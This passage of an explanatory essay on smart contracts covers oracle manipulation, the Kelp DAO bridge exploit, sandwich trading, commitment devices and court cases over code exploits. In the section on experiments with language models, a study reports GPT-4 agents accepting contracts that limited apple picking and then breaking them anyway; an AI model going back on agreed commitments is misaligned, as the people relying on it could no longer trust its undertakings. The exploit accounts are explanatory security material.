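This protection exposes the lender to losses in a real crash. If ether drops from 2,500 to 1,400 at once, the average takes about seven minutes to fall below 2,250, and until then the contract blocks liquidation even though the collateral is already worth less than the debt. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) argues that lending services could safely use the current price if exchanges set fees high enough to make manipulation unprofitable, but honest traders would have to pay those fees too.

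Oracles can also combine prices from several pools, and here the median isn't always the better choice, because moving a pool's price costs money, whereas a dishonest reporter can name any number for free. Müller and colleagues find that an average weighted by pool size is more expensive to shift slightly than a weighted median, because the cheapest attack on the average moves every pool, while an attack on the median only has to move pools holding half the weight. For large shifts, the average can become easier to manipulate, because once a pool's price has tripled, pushing it further gets cheaper and an attacker can concentrate on that one pool.

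Small markets are the easiest to manipulate. According to Mondaq, Drift's attackers inflated the price of their worthless token partly by trading with themselves on the exchange Raydium. In 2022, a trader used inflated prices to empty Mango Markets, and the case went to court.

### When corruption pays

All these designs have the same economic limit:

```
corruption pays if:
profit from a false report > cost of obtaining one
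```

*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) argues that a condition of this kind applies to every oracle that relies on incentives, including one run by a single company. Suppose each of five reporters has staked a million dollars and forfeits it for lying. Corrupting three of them costs about three million, which is enough to deter an attacker who would gain one million from a false price, but not one who would gain ten. An oracle can become unsafe without anyone changing it, because more contracts may start using its price while the deposits stay the same. If an oracle has always reported accurate prices, that may be only because corrupting it was never profitable.

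The profit from an attack is hard to measure. *STAKESURE* (2024), which applies the same test to blockchains, includes side bets on the turmoil the attack would cause. Older documentation for UMA, an oracle for disputed facts, describes a system in which each registered contract reports how much a corrupt oracle could take from it, and UMA totals the reports. A bet made elsewhere on the same outcome wouldn't appear in that total.

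UMA accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it before a deadline. Its token holders vote on disputes. They submit hidden votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24, so nobody can simply copy the majority. Those who vote with the minority lose money. UMA's *Governance* states that the cost of buying 65% of the tokens exceeds the profit from corrupting the vote. If that stops being true, UMA can raise the token price by charging contracts fees and using the money to buy tokens.

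The purchase price overstates the attacker's cost, however, since he still owns the tokens after the vote. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* gives the minimum cost as half the tokens multiplied by the fall in their price. If a system has ten million tokens at 10 dollars each, and half the votes are enough, buying half the tokens costs 50 million dollars. The attacker loses only 30 million of that if the false result reduces the price to 4 dollars, and nothing if the price doesn't fall.

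Polymarket, a site for betting on world events, uses UMA to settle disputes. A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* found that in nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, ten wallets cast more than half the votes. The foundation behind UMA says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and only 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts go to a vote. Still, a voter with a large bet can profit from a wrong answer without buying more tokens.

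Some disputes arise even when nobody lies, so more honest reporters wouldn't settle them. One contract asked whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports that the company sold 32 bitcoin by that date but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Both sides agreed about what had happened, but traders who had bet on "yes" pointed to the sale, while Polymarket pointed out that nobody had confirmed it in time. Over 60 million dollars in trades depended on the answer.

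The economic limit also assumes that an attacker has to buy the reporters or forfeit a deposit, but someone who breaks into the reporters' computers does neither.

### Messages from another blockchain

A contract on Ethereum can't read another blockchain, so a bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, depends on someone to report what happened on the other side. Kelp DAO issued a token called rsETH, backed by staked ether. Its bridge held rsETH in a contract on Ethereum and released it when it received a message that someone had given up the same amount on another chain, such as Unichain. The company LayerZero supplied the messaging system and ran the verifier that approved the messages.

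On 18 April 2026 a forged message led the contract to release 116,500 rsETH, worth about 292 million dollars. Nobody had given up any rsETH on Unichain, so the released tokens had no backing. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes the checks, and every one of them passed:

| What the contract checked | What it had to assume |
|---|---|
| The message named the registered partner contract on the other chain | The partner contract had really sent it |
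| The required number of verifiers had approved it, in this case one | One was enough |
| The signatures came from the verifier's registered keys | The verifier had seen the true records |

In March the attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious software, and used his access to reach the servers the verifier used to read other blockchains. They altered two of those servers in memory so that they returned false data to the verifier but correct data to the company's monitoring tools. On the day of the theft they flooded an outside server with traffic until it stopped responding, and the verifier fell back on the two altered servers. About an hour later the verifier signed the forged message, though the attackers had never stolen the signing keys.

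The attackers then deposited 89,567 of the tokens at Aave and borrowed ether worth $190 million, according to OpenZeppelin. Aave's contracts also worked as written. They accepted the rsETH as collateral because they could not detect that these tokens were unbacked.

Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) points out that the crucial assumption was in a setting, the required number of verifiers, which auditors reviewing the contract's code wouldn't normally examine. It is less clear who was to blame for the setting. LayerZero Labs says that Kelp reduced the required number from two to one, while OpenZeppelin calls a single verifier a common default that appeared in reference materials. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* reports that LayerZero later conceded it shouldn't have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers.

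Before the attack, anyone could have read on the blockchain that Kelp's bridge relied on one verifier, but not that someone had broken into the verifier's servers. *Lessons Not Learned* lists 72 attacks on bridges since 2021, with losses of $3.52 billion. In 29 of them, the code worked as intended and the attackers exploited the way people had set up or run the bridge. The weakness was visible on the blockchain beforehand in 21 of those 29.

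A second, independent verifier would have forced the attackers to deceive both at once. A bridge can also limit how fast money leaves. According to *Lessons Not Learned*, the most an attacker can take is the initial allowance plus whatever refills before someone stops the bridge. With a $1 million allowance that refilled at $1 million a day, Kelp would have lost $1.04 million if someone had stopped the bridge after an hour. But a customer who wanted to move $10 million would have to wait nine days, so the operators of a busy bridge would probably set a looser limit and accept a larger possible loss.

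### Whoever builds the block chooses the order

Even when every message is true, a contract can't control the order in which transactions run. Suppose ether really falls to 2,200 dollars, and one block contains the oracle's update, the borrower's `repay` and the lender's `liquidate`. The borrower gets her ether back if `repay` runs before `liquidate`, but the contract sells it if `liquidate` runs first. Both orders follow the rules, and whoever builds the block chooses between them, whether that is the validator or a specialist firm working for validators.

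Traders pay for favourable positions, and the best-known use of them is the sandwich trade. A trader wants to spend 100,000 tokens on ether in the pool described above. On her own, she would get 38.46 ether. Her transaction is visible to others before it enters a block, so an attacker arranges to buy just before her and sell just after:

| Step | Tokens in pool | Ether in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,500,000 | 1,000 |
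| Attacker buys 38.46 ether for 100,000 tokens | 2,600,000 | 961.54 |
| Trader buys 35.61 ether for 100,000 tokens | 2,700,000 | 925.93 |
| Attacker sells 38.46 ether for 107,681 tokens | 2,592,319 | 964.39 |

The attacker makes 7,681 tokens before fees, and the trader gets 2.85 ether less for the same money. (Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, later faced prosecution for turning the tables on traders who do this.)

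Her simplest defence is to require a minimum amount of ether in return. If she sets it at 38, her trade fails under this attack and she keeps her tokens. The attacker can still make a smaller purchase that leaves her with exactly 38, so she should set the minimum close to the amount she expects. But if she sets it too close, ordinary price movements will make her trade fail.

She can also send the transaction privately to a builder, but then she has to trust the builder. Some exchanges collect trades into batches and give everyone in a batch the same price, so the order within it doesn't matter. Others have users encrypt their trades until the order is fixed.

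Another approach returns some of the profit to the people it came from. The *Post-Mortem* that Chaos Labs published on Aave's forum reports that liquidators gained about 499 ether from bonuses and the wrong price after Aave's faulty price update. It also reports that Aave recovered 141 ether through refunds from BuilderNet, a network of block builders.

### Houses, parcels and bonds

When the loan contract sends the borrower 1 ether, she has the ether, because owning ether just means controlling an entry in the blockchain's records. Most property isn't like this. If she had pledged a token that represented her house, the contract could transfer the token to the lender, but it couldn't change the land registry or make her move out. A lock controlled by the token's holder, like the one on the car in Szabo's example, would help the lender a little, but he would still need an official or a court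 if she called a locksmith.

Deliveries also raise the problem of evidence. A contract can hold a buyer's payment and release it when the courier reports that the parcel has arrived. If the parcel contains bricks instead of the goods, the report is still true and the seller still gets paid. The parties can ask for better evidence. For example, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026), in *Cognitive oracles*, propose using signed satellite images to check that forests planted for carbon credits are still standing, with a human jury to settle disputes. A contract could then withhold credits from an owner who cut down the trees, though someone would still have to replant them.

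The contract for a tokenised bond can keep the list of holders and divide each interest payment among them within seconds, but only if the issuer has paid in the money. If the issuer stops paying, the contract can record the default, but the holders have to pursue the issuer's other assets like any other creditors.

The borrower's own loan has the same weakness in its tokens, which are probably the part she worries about least. Her 1,500 dollar tokens are worth $1,500 only as long as people expect the issuer to honour them. If the issuer fails, the contract will still accept 1,500 tokens as full repayment and return her ether. The lender will receive the number of tokens the code promised, but they may be worth very little.

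## What a commitment in code is worth to the parties

Suppose nobody can replace the code of the borrower's loan, the code has no bugs, and the oracle is honest. The borrower and lender then have a promise that neither can break, which ordinary contracts rarely provide. Economists studied such promises long before blockchains existed and found that they matter most when one side has to spend money before the other side performs.

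### A supplier who won't invest

A manufacturer wants a part that fits only his machine. To make it, a supplier must first spend 60 on tools she can't use for any other customer. The part is worth 100 to him and costs her nothing more to make, so the deal would leave them 40 better off in total.

They agree on a price of 75. But once she has bought the tools, he says he will pay less. She can't recover the 60 she spent, and nobody else wants the part, so the two are now bargaining over the full 100. If they split it evenly, she gets 50 and loses 10 overall. She expects this, so she never buys the tools.

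| | Supplier | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't invest | 0 | 0 |
| She invests and they bargain afterwards | -10 | 50 |
| She invests at a binding price of 75 | 15 | 25 |

Economists call this the hold-up problem. It hurts the manufacturer too, so he would rather be unable to go back on his word. He would then make 25 instead of nothing.

*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) gives real examples of the hold-up problem. The actor James Gandolfini threatened to stop filming *The Sopranos* unless HBO raised his pay from $400,000 to $800,000 an episode, and HBO agreed. In another case, a company took fishermen from San Francisco to Alaska, having agreed to pay them $50 each for the season plus two cents per salmon. Once there, they refused to fish for less than $100. The fishermen won at trial, but the company won on appeal in 1902.

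The courts disagreed partly because a demand for more money can also be a fair response to changed circumstances. The fishermen may reasonably have thought the company's nets were inadequate. Judges can't uphold every new price without rewarding hold-up, or reject every one without preventing sensible changes.

Two firms can also protect themselves by merging, or by relying on the prospect of future orders and on their reputations. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* points out that reputation may work less well on a blockchain, because people there often use pseudonyms that are hard to connect with their past conduct.

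### Bargaining around the code

The manufacturer could deposit 75 in a smart contract that pays the supplier when he confirms delivery and refunds him after a month if he doesn't. This doesn't commit him to paying 75, because he can refuse to confirm unless she secretly hands back 25. If she says no, she gets nothing for the part, so she is in the same position as before. If she agrees, she ends up with 50, although the blockchain records a payment of 75.

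To protect her, the code has to change what each side loses if the deal collapses. Suppose the contract destroys an amount K of the manufacturer's money unless he confirms delivery. By reaching an agreement, the two now save K as well as gaining 100. If they split that total evenly, then:

```
supplier's income = (100 + K) / 2
```

With the penalty K at 50, she gets 75, which covers her tools and leaves her 15, even if the two can make any side deal. With K at 100, she gets the full 100 and he makes nothing, so too large a penalty lets her hold him up.

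Holden and Malani propose a penalty that neither side can cancel. This is hard to achieve with an ordinary contract, because courts often refuse to enforce a penalty that exceeds the actual loss. The money should also go to a third party, since paying it to the other side would distort that side's incentives, but then the two contracting parties both gain by agreeing not to pay it.

In Holden and Malani's version, the smart contract sends the money to randomly generated accounts and publishes their private keys. Any stranger can take it, as if someone had announced that there was a pile of cash on a street corner. A judge can't easily recover money from anonymous strangers. If a court orders the supplier to compensate the manufacturer for the penalty, the code can raise the penalty by the same amount. (All this assumes that nobody can override the network, as Arbitrum's council can.)

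Holden and Malani accept that the two sides could honour the price in the code and offset it in a separate deal, for example by agreeing on a second order at 25 below the normal price. They propose that the contract monitor for further deals and impose the penalty if it detects one. It can read the blockchain, and the parties could also give it access to their bank accounts and email.

This answer is weak. Holden and Malani concede that the contract couldn't monitor in-person conversations and that some banks don't offer the necessary access. The contract might also punish an honest second order, and the supplier could return the 25 through a relative's account. So the objection succeeds against a contract that only fixes a price. It is weaker against a penalty like K, which works even when the parties bargain, but a contract with such a penalty needs a reliable way to detect whether the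 part arrived.

The parties also need enough money to cover the penalty, and the code imposes it even for an honest mistake, such as sending a draft offer by accident. Holden and Malani disclose that Malani advised a blockchain company and that both had consulted for a blockchain startup.

### Allowing changes within limits

A contract can let the parties renegotiate under fixed rules instead of blocking every change. Holden and Malani describe one such scheme, by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, and illustrate it with invented figures for Apple and Corning, which makes glass for phones.

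Each company can invest 5. Apple's investment raises the value of the glass from 32 to 40, and Corning's lowers the cost of making it from 16 to 10. If both invest, their total gain after subtracting the investments is 20, compared with 16 if neither does. But if they split the gains evenly afterwards, Apple keeps 4 of the 8 it creates and Corning keeps 3 of its 6. Both shares are less than the 5 each would invest, so neither invests.

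Under the scheme, Apple may make one final offer. Corning can accept it or insist on a default deal, which is five sixths of a unit for 23.33. Corning's profit from the default deal is:

```
if it invested:      23.33 - (5/6)*10 - 5 = 10
if it didn't invest: 23.33 - (5/6)*16     = 10
```

Corning loses nothing by investing, and a slightly different default would make investing better for it than not investing. Apple's best offer is to buy a whole unit at a price that leaves Corning as well off as under the default. Apple then keeps the full 8 from its own investment, so it invests too.

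The scheme fails if Apple can make a second offer or refuse the default deal, and the smart contract would penalise it for doing either. But the companies need to know all these figures when they sign. Holden and Malani also cite research by Aghion and others showing that even a slight disagreement about the value or the cost can allow worse outcomes. Holden and Malani admit that businesses rarely use such schemes. Parties who don't know enough to design one can only choose between blocking all renegotiation and allowing all of it.

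### The cost of rigidity

An unbreakable promise still binds when both sides would be better off breaking it. Suppose that, with probability p, the supplier's part turns out to have a flaw that wrecks any machine it goes into. Sensible partners would cancel. If the penalty for cancelling is high enough, they go ahead anyway and together lose an amount L, which includes the money she spent on tools. The contract is worth having only if:

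```
(1 - p) * 40 > p * L
```

If L is 160, p must be below 20%:

| Chance of the flaw | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 20% | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 30% | 28 | 48 | -20 |

The unbreakable contract is worth 20 compared with having no deal. Two firms that trusted each other would do better, because they would cancel when they found the flaw and lose only the 60 spent on tools. With a 10% chance of a flaw, their deal would be worth 36 minus 6, or 30. The unbreakable contract is therefore useful only to firms that don't trust each other.

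The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore helped develop the theory of incomplete contracts, which explains why such surprises are normal. People can't foresee every event, and writing a clause for each one would be impractical. Courts also often can't verify what happened. The parties therefore leave gaps and fill them later by bargaining. A program can't leave a gap in this sense, because it will do something in every situation, including those its author never considered.

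In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore also saw a benefit in rigid terms. They argued that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. Flexible terms leave more room for disappointment, and a party who feels cheated may do only the minimum the contract requires. A fixed price can prevent this, but it adapts badly to new circumstances.

In *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017), Jeremy Sklaroff argued that ordinary contracts are flexible in ways that code isn't. The parties can use vague terms such as "reasonable efforts" to postpone the details until they matter. They can also choose not to enforce a term, as when a landlord overlooks a late payment from a good tenant. A programmer has to settle all these details beforehand, and most of that work is wasted because most of the situations it covers never arise.

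Holden and Malani see an advantage in code's predictability. In their example, a hurricane destroys the factory of a seller who had promised to deliver goods on Friday or pay $150. One judge might excuse the seller, and another might make the seller pay. The parties can't predict which, so they have to allow for the risk when they set the price. Code gives one answer, which they can find out by running it in advance. They can also adopt standard code to fill common gaps. But code helps only with events that the parties or whoever wrote the standard code thought of.

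One compromise is a `cancel` function that needs both signatures. If the contract can detect delivery without the manufacturer's help, the supplier is no worse off, because she can refuse to sign, deliver the part and collect her 75. If the part turns out to be dangerous, both sides have a reason to cancel, but she can demand a large payment for her signature because the manufacturer would lose so much if the deal went ahead. The function prevents the waste but may leave him open to this kind of hold-up.

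### A contract that the seller can switch off

A smart contract can be valuable even if one side is free to abandon it. The Coase conjecture concerns a seller who can't commit to a high price. Suppose she owns a painting that a buyer values at 300 with 80% probability and at 100 otherwise. If she could commit to a price of 300, she would make 240 on average. Without that commitment, she will be tempted to lower the price if he declines, so he waits. If she can change the price very often, she ends up selling almost at once for about 100.

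Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2021), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, show that she can do better with a contract, even if she can switch it off and offer a new one in any round. With the numbers above, their contract works like this:

1. The buyer privately reports his valuation to the contract. If he reports 300, it sells him the painting for about 163 with a probability of seven eighths. If he reports 100, he gets nothing in this round.
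2. In every later round, the contract sells with a small fixed probability, which is the same for both reports. The price is whatever valuation he reported.
3. The seller never sees the report, only whether there was a sale.

A buyer who values the painting at 300 could pretend to value it at 100, but he would probably wait a long time for it. The price of 163 is just low enough to make honesty worthwhile.

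If the first round ends without a sale, the chance that the buyer values the painting at 300 has fallen from 80% to one third. A new contract would then bring the seller no more than 100 on average, whether she sold for 100 or held out for 300. The old contract is worth slightly more, so she leaves it running. It can still charge 300 to a buyer who reported 300. If she switched it off, she would lose his report and have to offer him a lower price to get him to reveal his valuation again.

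The seller makes about 144 overall, allowing for the delay, which is 44 more than the Coase conjecture predicts but still well below 240. The buyer's average gain falls by 64, from 160 to 96. The seller gets 44 of that, and the other 20 is wasted because the painting sometimes changes hands late. The contract doesn't bind the seller, but it is valuable to her because it holds information that she can't see.

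The model has one buyer, two possible valuations and a seller who knows the probability of each. Brzustowski and colleagues don't know which contract would be best for the seller. Earlier research found that the Coase conjecture still holds if each contract can last only one round. The result also depends on secrecy, which is hard to maintain on a public blockchain. Brzustowski and colleagues suggest that the buyer encrypt his report and supply the key in each round, with a wrong key counting as a refusal.

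### Newcomers and cartels

Contracts in code can also change competition between sellers. A customer may avoid an unknown firm because it might take her money and not deliver. If a contract pays the firm only on delivery, she has less reason to prefer an established one. *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2019) concludes that smart contracts can bring in new competitors this way and make consumers better off.

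The computers that maintain a blockchain have to share information about transactions, and firms can use that information to collude. Suppose two firms have agreed on a high price, and each earns 5 a month. If one secretly undercuts the other, it earns 10 a month until the other notices and starts a price war. If that takes a year, cheating brings in an extra 60. If shared records reveal it within a month, cheating brings in only an extra 5, so the cartel is more likely to last. Cong and He therefore expect blockchains to make a wider range of market outcomes possible, and discuss what this means for competition law.

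### Programs that read each other

So far, the two sides have signed one contract. They could also write separate programs that act for them and let each program read the other. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Your payoff is:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
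| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you gain by defecting. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose both submit this:

```
if other_program == this_program:
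    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If you submit anything else, the other program defects and you get at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so this is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz showed that programs can also support many other outcomes, including very unequal ones, as long as each player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself.

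An Ethereum contract can read another contract's code hash, so it could run this test, though a match isn't enough if the contracts are proxies or have adjustable settings. If a program runs outside the blockchain, the other player needs proof that the code he reads is the code that is running.

Comparing texts is also too strict, because two programs that differ only in a variable's name will defect against each other. Later designs instead check what the other program will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them.

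This looks circular, since each program seems to be waiting for the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem solves the problem. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. So if the statement "both cooperate" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this conditional can also prove that both cooperate. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate, even if their texts are quite different.

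Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The 5% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, when one program cooperates outright, and that cooperation is then copied at each step back to the start. A player who always defects against this program gets a payoff of 5 only 5% of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, so they would do better by cooperating.

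All these programs have to be open to inspection, and many people would rather keep theirs private. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect these people to ask a trusted mediator to vouch for their programs instead. The mediator could take bribes to misreport what a program does, and no single player would have the evidence to expose the mediator.

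### When the first to commit takes everything

The penalty that protected the supplier can also be used against her. Suppose she has bought her tools without a binding contract and expects to bargain and get 50 for the part. The manufacturer then deploys a contract that will destroy 200 of his own money if he pays more than 1 for it.

Before he did this, she could have ignored his threat to walk away, since he would have lost 50 by carrying it out. Now he would lose far more by giving in. If she cares only about money, she accepts 1, and her loss grows from 10 to 59. Holden and Malani's penalty helped her because both sides agreed to it before she invested, whereas he imposed this one alone, after she had spent the money.

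If she had moved first, she could have used a contract that would destroy her own money unless she received at least 99, leaving him with at most 1. If both of them do this without seeing the other's contract, no price satisfies both contracts, and either they lose the whole 100 or one of them pays the penalty.

*Game Theory on the Blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) analyses how a smart contract can make an otherwise empty threat believable by committing a player to act against his own interests in certain situations. If only one player can deploy a contract, he has the same advantage as a leader who moves first and knows that everyone else must respond. If others can deploy contracts too, the first contract can respond to theirs, for example by refusing any deal with someone who has made a commitment of her own. The paper also proves that computing the best strategy is extremely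 hard in general.

The extortion works only if the victim sees the commitment and believes that nobody can undo it. Even then, a human supplier might refuse an offer of 1 out of anger, though this costs her money, while a software agent that only maximises profit would accept.

Sun and colleagues, several of whom work at the Ethereum Foundation or Flashbots, a company that studies transaction ordering, expect agents to compete to commit first. An agent might flood the network with traffic so that nobody receives its rivals' commitments, and block builders could sell the first position. Sun and colleagues also cite experiments in which software agents learned by trial and error to propose contracts to each other. Some proposers took nearly all the gains from cooperation.

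### Experiments with language models

Flashbots' *Efficacy of Commitment Devices (CDs) in Multi-Agent Games* tests whether language models can use such commitments. Agents based on Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with contracts that could bind them to certain behaviour. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, a fine of 3 for defecting would be enough to make cooperation the better choice, because defecting would then yield 2 instead of 5, or -2 instead of 1.

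The second was a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. In the third, the harvest game, players pick apples from a shared orchard, and picking too many now leaves fewer for later. With contracts, the agents cooperated much more in the simpler games and reached the best outcome for the group. Results in more complicated games were mixed, which the researchers attributed to the models' limited reasoning.

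The published summary gives no figures, so we can't tell how large the effect was. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may handle the harder games better. The researchers fixed the set of possible contracts beforehand, so the agents didn't have to write their own terms. The summary also doesn't report whether any agents tried to extort the others by committing first.

GPT-4 was the most willing to cooperate, sometimes to its own disadvantage. In the harvest game, it proposed or accepted contracts that restricted picking nearby apples, even when it was standing where apples were plentiful. It then picked them anyway and incurred the penalty. The GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 agents turned down contracts more often and rarely had this problem.

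## What courts decide when the code allowed it

A commitment in code is worth less if a court can undo it afterwards. The flawed loan contract pools a hundred borrowers' ether and pays out 1 ether on every call to `repay`. Suppose a borrower who has already repaid notices this and makes 99 more calls. She now has everyone's ether and the other 99 borrowers want theirs back, but every node that re-runs her transactions will confirm that the contract followed its code.

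In 2026, two criminal cases in the federal court in Manhattan raised much the same problem but ended in opposite ways. On 7 October, a jury convicted Jonathan Spalletta of computer fraud and money laundering for draining about $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance. On 16 November, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who had taken about $25 million from other people's trading bots.

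### Permitted moves and agreed moves

The borrower's best defence is that the others consented. They chose to join a system with published rules and no terms of use, and they could have read `repay` or paid someone to read it. Similarly, a poker player who bluffs hasn't cheated anyone, because everyone at the table chose a game that allows bluffing. If a court now adds an unwritten rule against calling `repay` twice, it takes money from the one person who studied the program and gives it to people who didn't. It also makes every other result less certain, because anyone who loses money can claim that the code wasn't supposed to do that.

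The usual reply to "code is law" is that contract, fraud and computer crime law apply to people, whatever software they use. If a vending machine drops all its stock when someone presses two buttons at once, its owner hasn't agreed to give the stock away. A contract depends on what the parties agreed to, and few people who deposit ether would say they agreed to let a stranger take it by repeating a call. Criminal law also protects people who never signed anything.

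The code can still matter in court. Courts often have to decide what someone promised, stated or authorised, and where nobody wrote any terms, the code may be the best evidence. The law firm WilmerHale argues in *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) that what a platform's code allows can shape what its users are entitled to expect from each other.

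### Promising not to sue

Users could also agree beforehand to accept whatever the code does. Hinkes explains in *The Limits of Code Deference* that a project might want this because a court order to freeze or stop a contract may be impossible to carry out. If it can be carried out, it also affects users who have nothing to do with the dispute. But the law governs both the assets and the people who use them, so Hinkes concludes that any binding promise not to sue has to be a legal agreement. The code's outcome is then final only if a court enforces that agreement.

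The DAO tried to disclaim any legal relationship among its participants and made it hard to tell who they were. Two later investment funds instead formed Delaware companies. Members of MetaCartel Ventures promise, as far as the law allows, not to sue over the code's results, but their agreement treats "exceptional" results as errors and sends them to an internal procedure. Under The LAO's agreement, an action by its code counts as approved in writing by a majority of members, which narrows the right to sue without ending it. Hinkes also discusses an untested design in which a lawsuit would make the venture wind itself up and return everyone to an agreed earlier position.

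He thinks none of these methods can rule out every lawsuit, but some offer a cheaper way to settle a dispute. MetaCartel's approach looks the most sensible for the hundred borrowers, since it would hold them to an ordinary liquidation at 150% and let someone decide the case of the emptied pool. None of these agreements could stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, because prosecutors didn't sign them.

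### Uranium Finance: a check that was 100 times too weak

Uranium was an exchange built from two-asset pools. Before paying anyone, its contract had to check that the product of a pool's balances, x times y, hadn't fallen below its old value, k. Programmers scale such numbers up to avoid fractions, and analysts who studied the attack found that Uranium's developers had used two different scales. Leaving out fees, the check looked like this:

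```
intended:  (10000*x) * (10000*y) >= 10000*10000 * k
deployed:  (10000*x) * (10000*y) >= 1000*1000 * k
```

The deployed line let the product of the pool's ether and token balances fall to a hundredth of k. From a pool of 1,000 ether and 2,500,000 tokens, a trader could take 990 ether and pay almost nothing, because the remaining 10 ether times 2,500,000 tokens is exactly a hundredth of the original product.

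According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million*, Spalletta first used a bug to collect about $1.4 million in rewards from the exchange, Uranium. He allegedly returned most of it in exchange for keeping $386,000 as a "bug bounty", which prosecutors called a sham. He wrote to someone about this attack, "There was a bug in a smart contract, and I exploited it". Three weeks after the first attack, on 28 April 2021, he allegedly used a different bug, an error in the withdrawal limits on 26 pools, to take about $53.3 million. Uranium shut down for lack of funds.

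At the start of the trial, his lawyers argued that the government couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", Bishop (2026) reports in *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. They also argued that he hadn't hacked anything, because he had used the contracts' public functions, without false credentials or malicious code, according to The Straits Times' *Pokemon collector found guilty in US$55 million crypto hack case*. In closing, they said the withdrawals hadn't damaged the exchange, Bishop reports.

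The last argument concerned damage, a central element of the computer-fraud charge. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A believer in "code is law" can argue that Uranium's data stayed intact because every new balance was what the program should have produced from the defendant's requests. A prosecutor can answer that an exchange with empty pools is no longer available to anyone. The jury convicted him on both counts after deliberating for just over two hours.

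After the verdict, U.S. Attorney Jamie McDonald said in a statement carried by Townhall that Spalletta had exploited vulnerabilities in code to steal. But juries don't give reasons, and this one also had to decide who carried out the exploit, so nobody can be sure what it thought of the argument about public functions. Judge Jed Rakoff will sentence Spalletta on 16 February 2027. The maximum sentence is 10 years for computer fraud and 20 for money laundering. Spalletta can still appeal.

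A court doesn't have to change a contract's result if it can act against the person who profited from it. The conviction left the blockchain's record as it was, but the authorities seized about 31 million dollars in cryptocurrency in February 2025 and later took rare trading cards worth more than 3 million dollars from Spalletta's home.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers: bait for sandwich traders

The Peraire-Buenos ran an Ethereum validator, and their victims ran bots that make sandwich trades. Most validators let specialists assemble their blocks. An intermediary called a relay hides a finished block's contents until the validator has signed its header, so that the validator can't copy or change the trades inside. BTC-ECHO, a German news site, and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) describe what happened in April 2023:

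1. Just before their validator's turn, the brothers placed eight purchases in the public queue as lures. Several bots arranged to buy ahead of them.
2. The relay offered the validator a block containing the bots' trades. The validator signed a header with two fields set to zero, so the block could never be valid. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents.
3. Ethereum's network rejected the faulty block. The brothers then proposed their own, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the lures with sales of the same tokens.

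Suppose a pool holds 10 ether and 1,000 units of a token that few people trade. A bot spends 90 ether and gets 900 units, expecting the lure to push the price up further. Instead, the brothers sell 900 units they already own and receive the bot's 90 ether. The bot's units would now sell for less than 5 ether. The real trade took about 12 seconds, and the brothers paid a penalty of around 1 ether for signing two blocks.

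Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, which requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing the person who receives it. In their opening statement, prosecutors called the trade a "high-speed bait-and-switch", according to Raymond in *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*, while the defence called it a legitimate strategy in a very competitive market. The jury couldn't agree, and Judge Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. One juror said it had been a struggle to find the right legal standard, according to International Business Times UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*.

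A year later Clarke ruled that no reasonable jury could have convicted them on the evidence. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) sets out her reasons. The lures carried no promise that the bots would get a place in any particular block. The government hadn't proved that the signature meant "I will publish a valid block" rather than "I will propose this block or pay the penalty". Clarke also found that the zeros hadn't influenced the relay, which never checked them.

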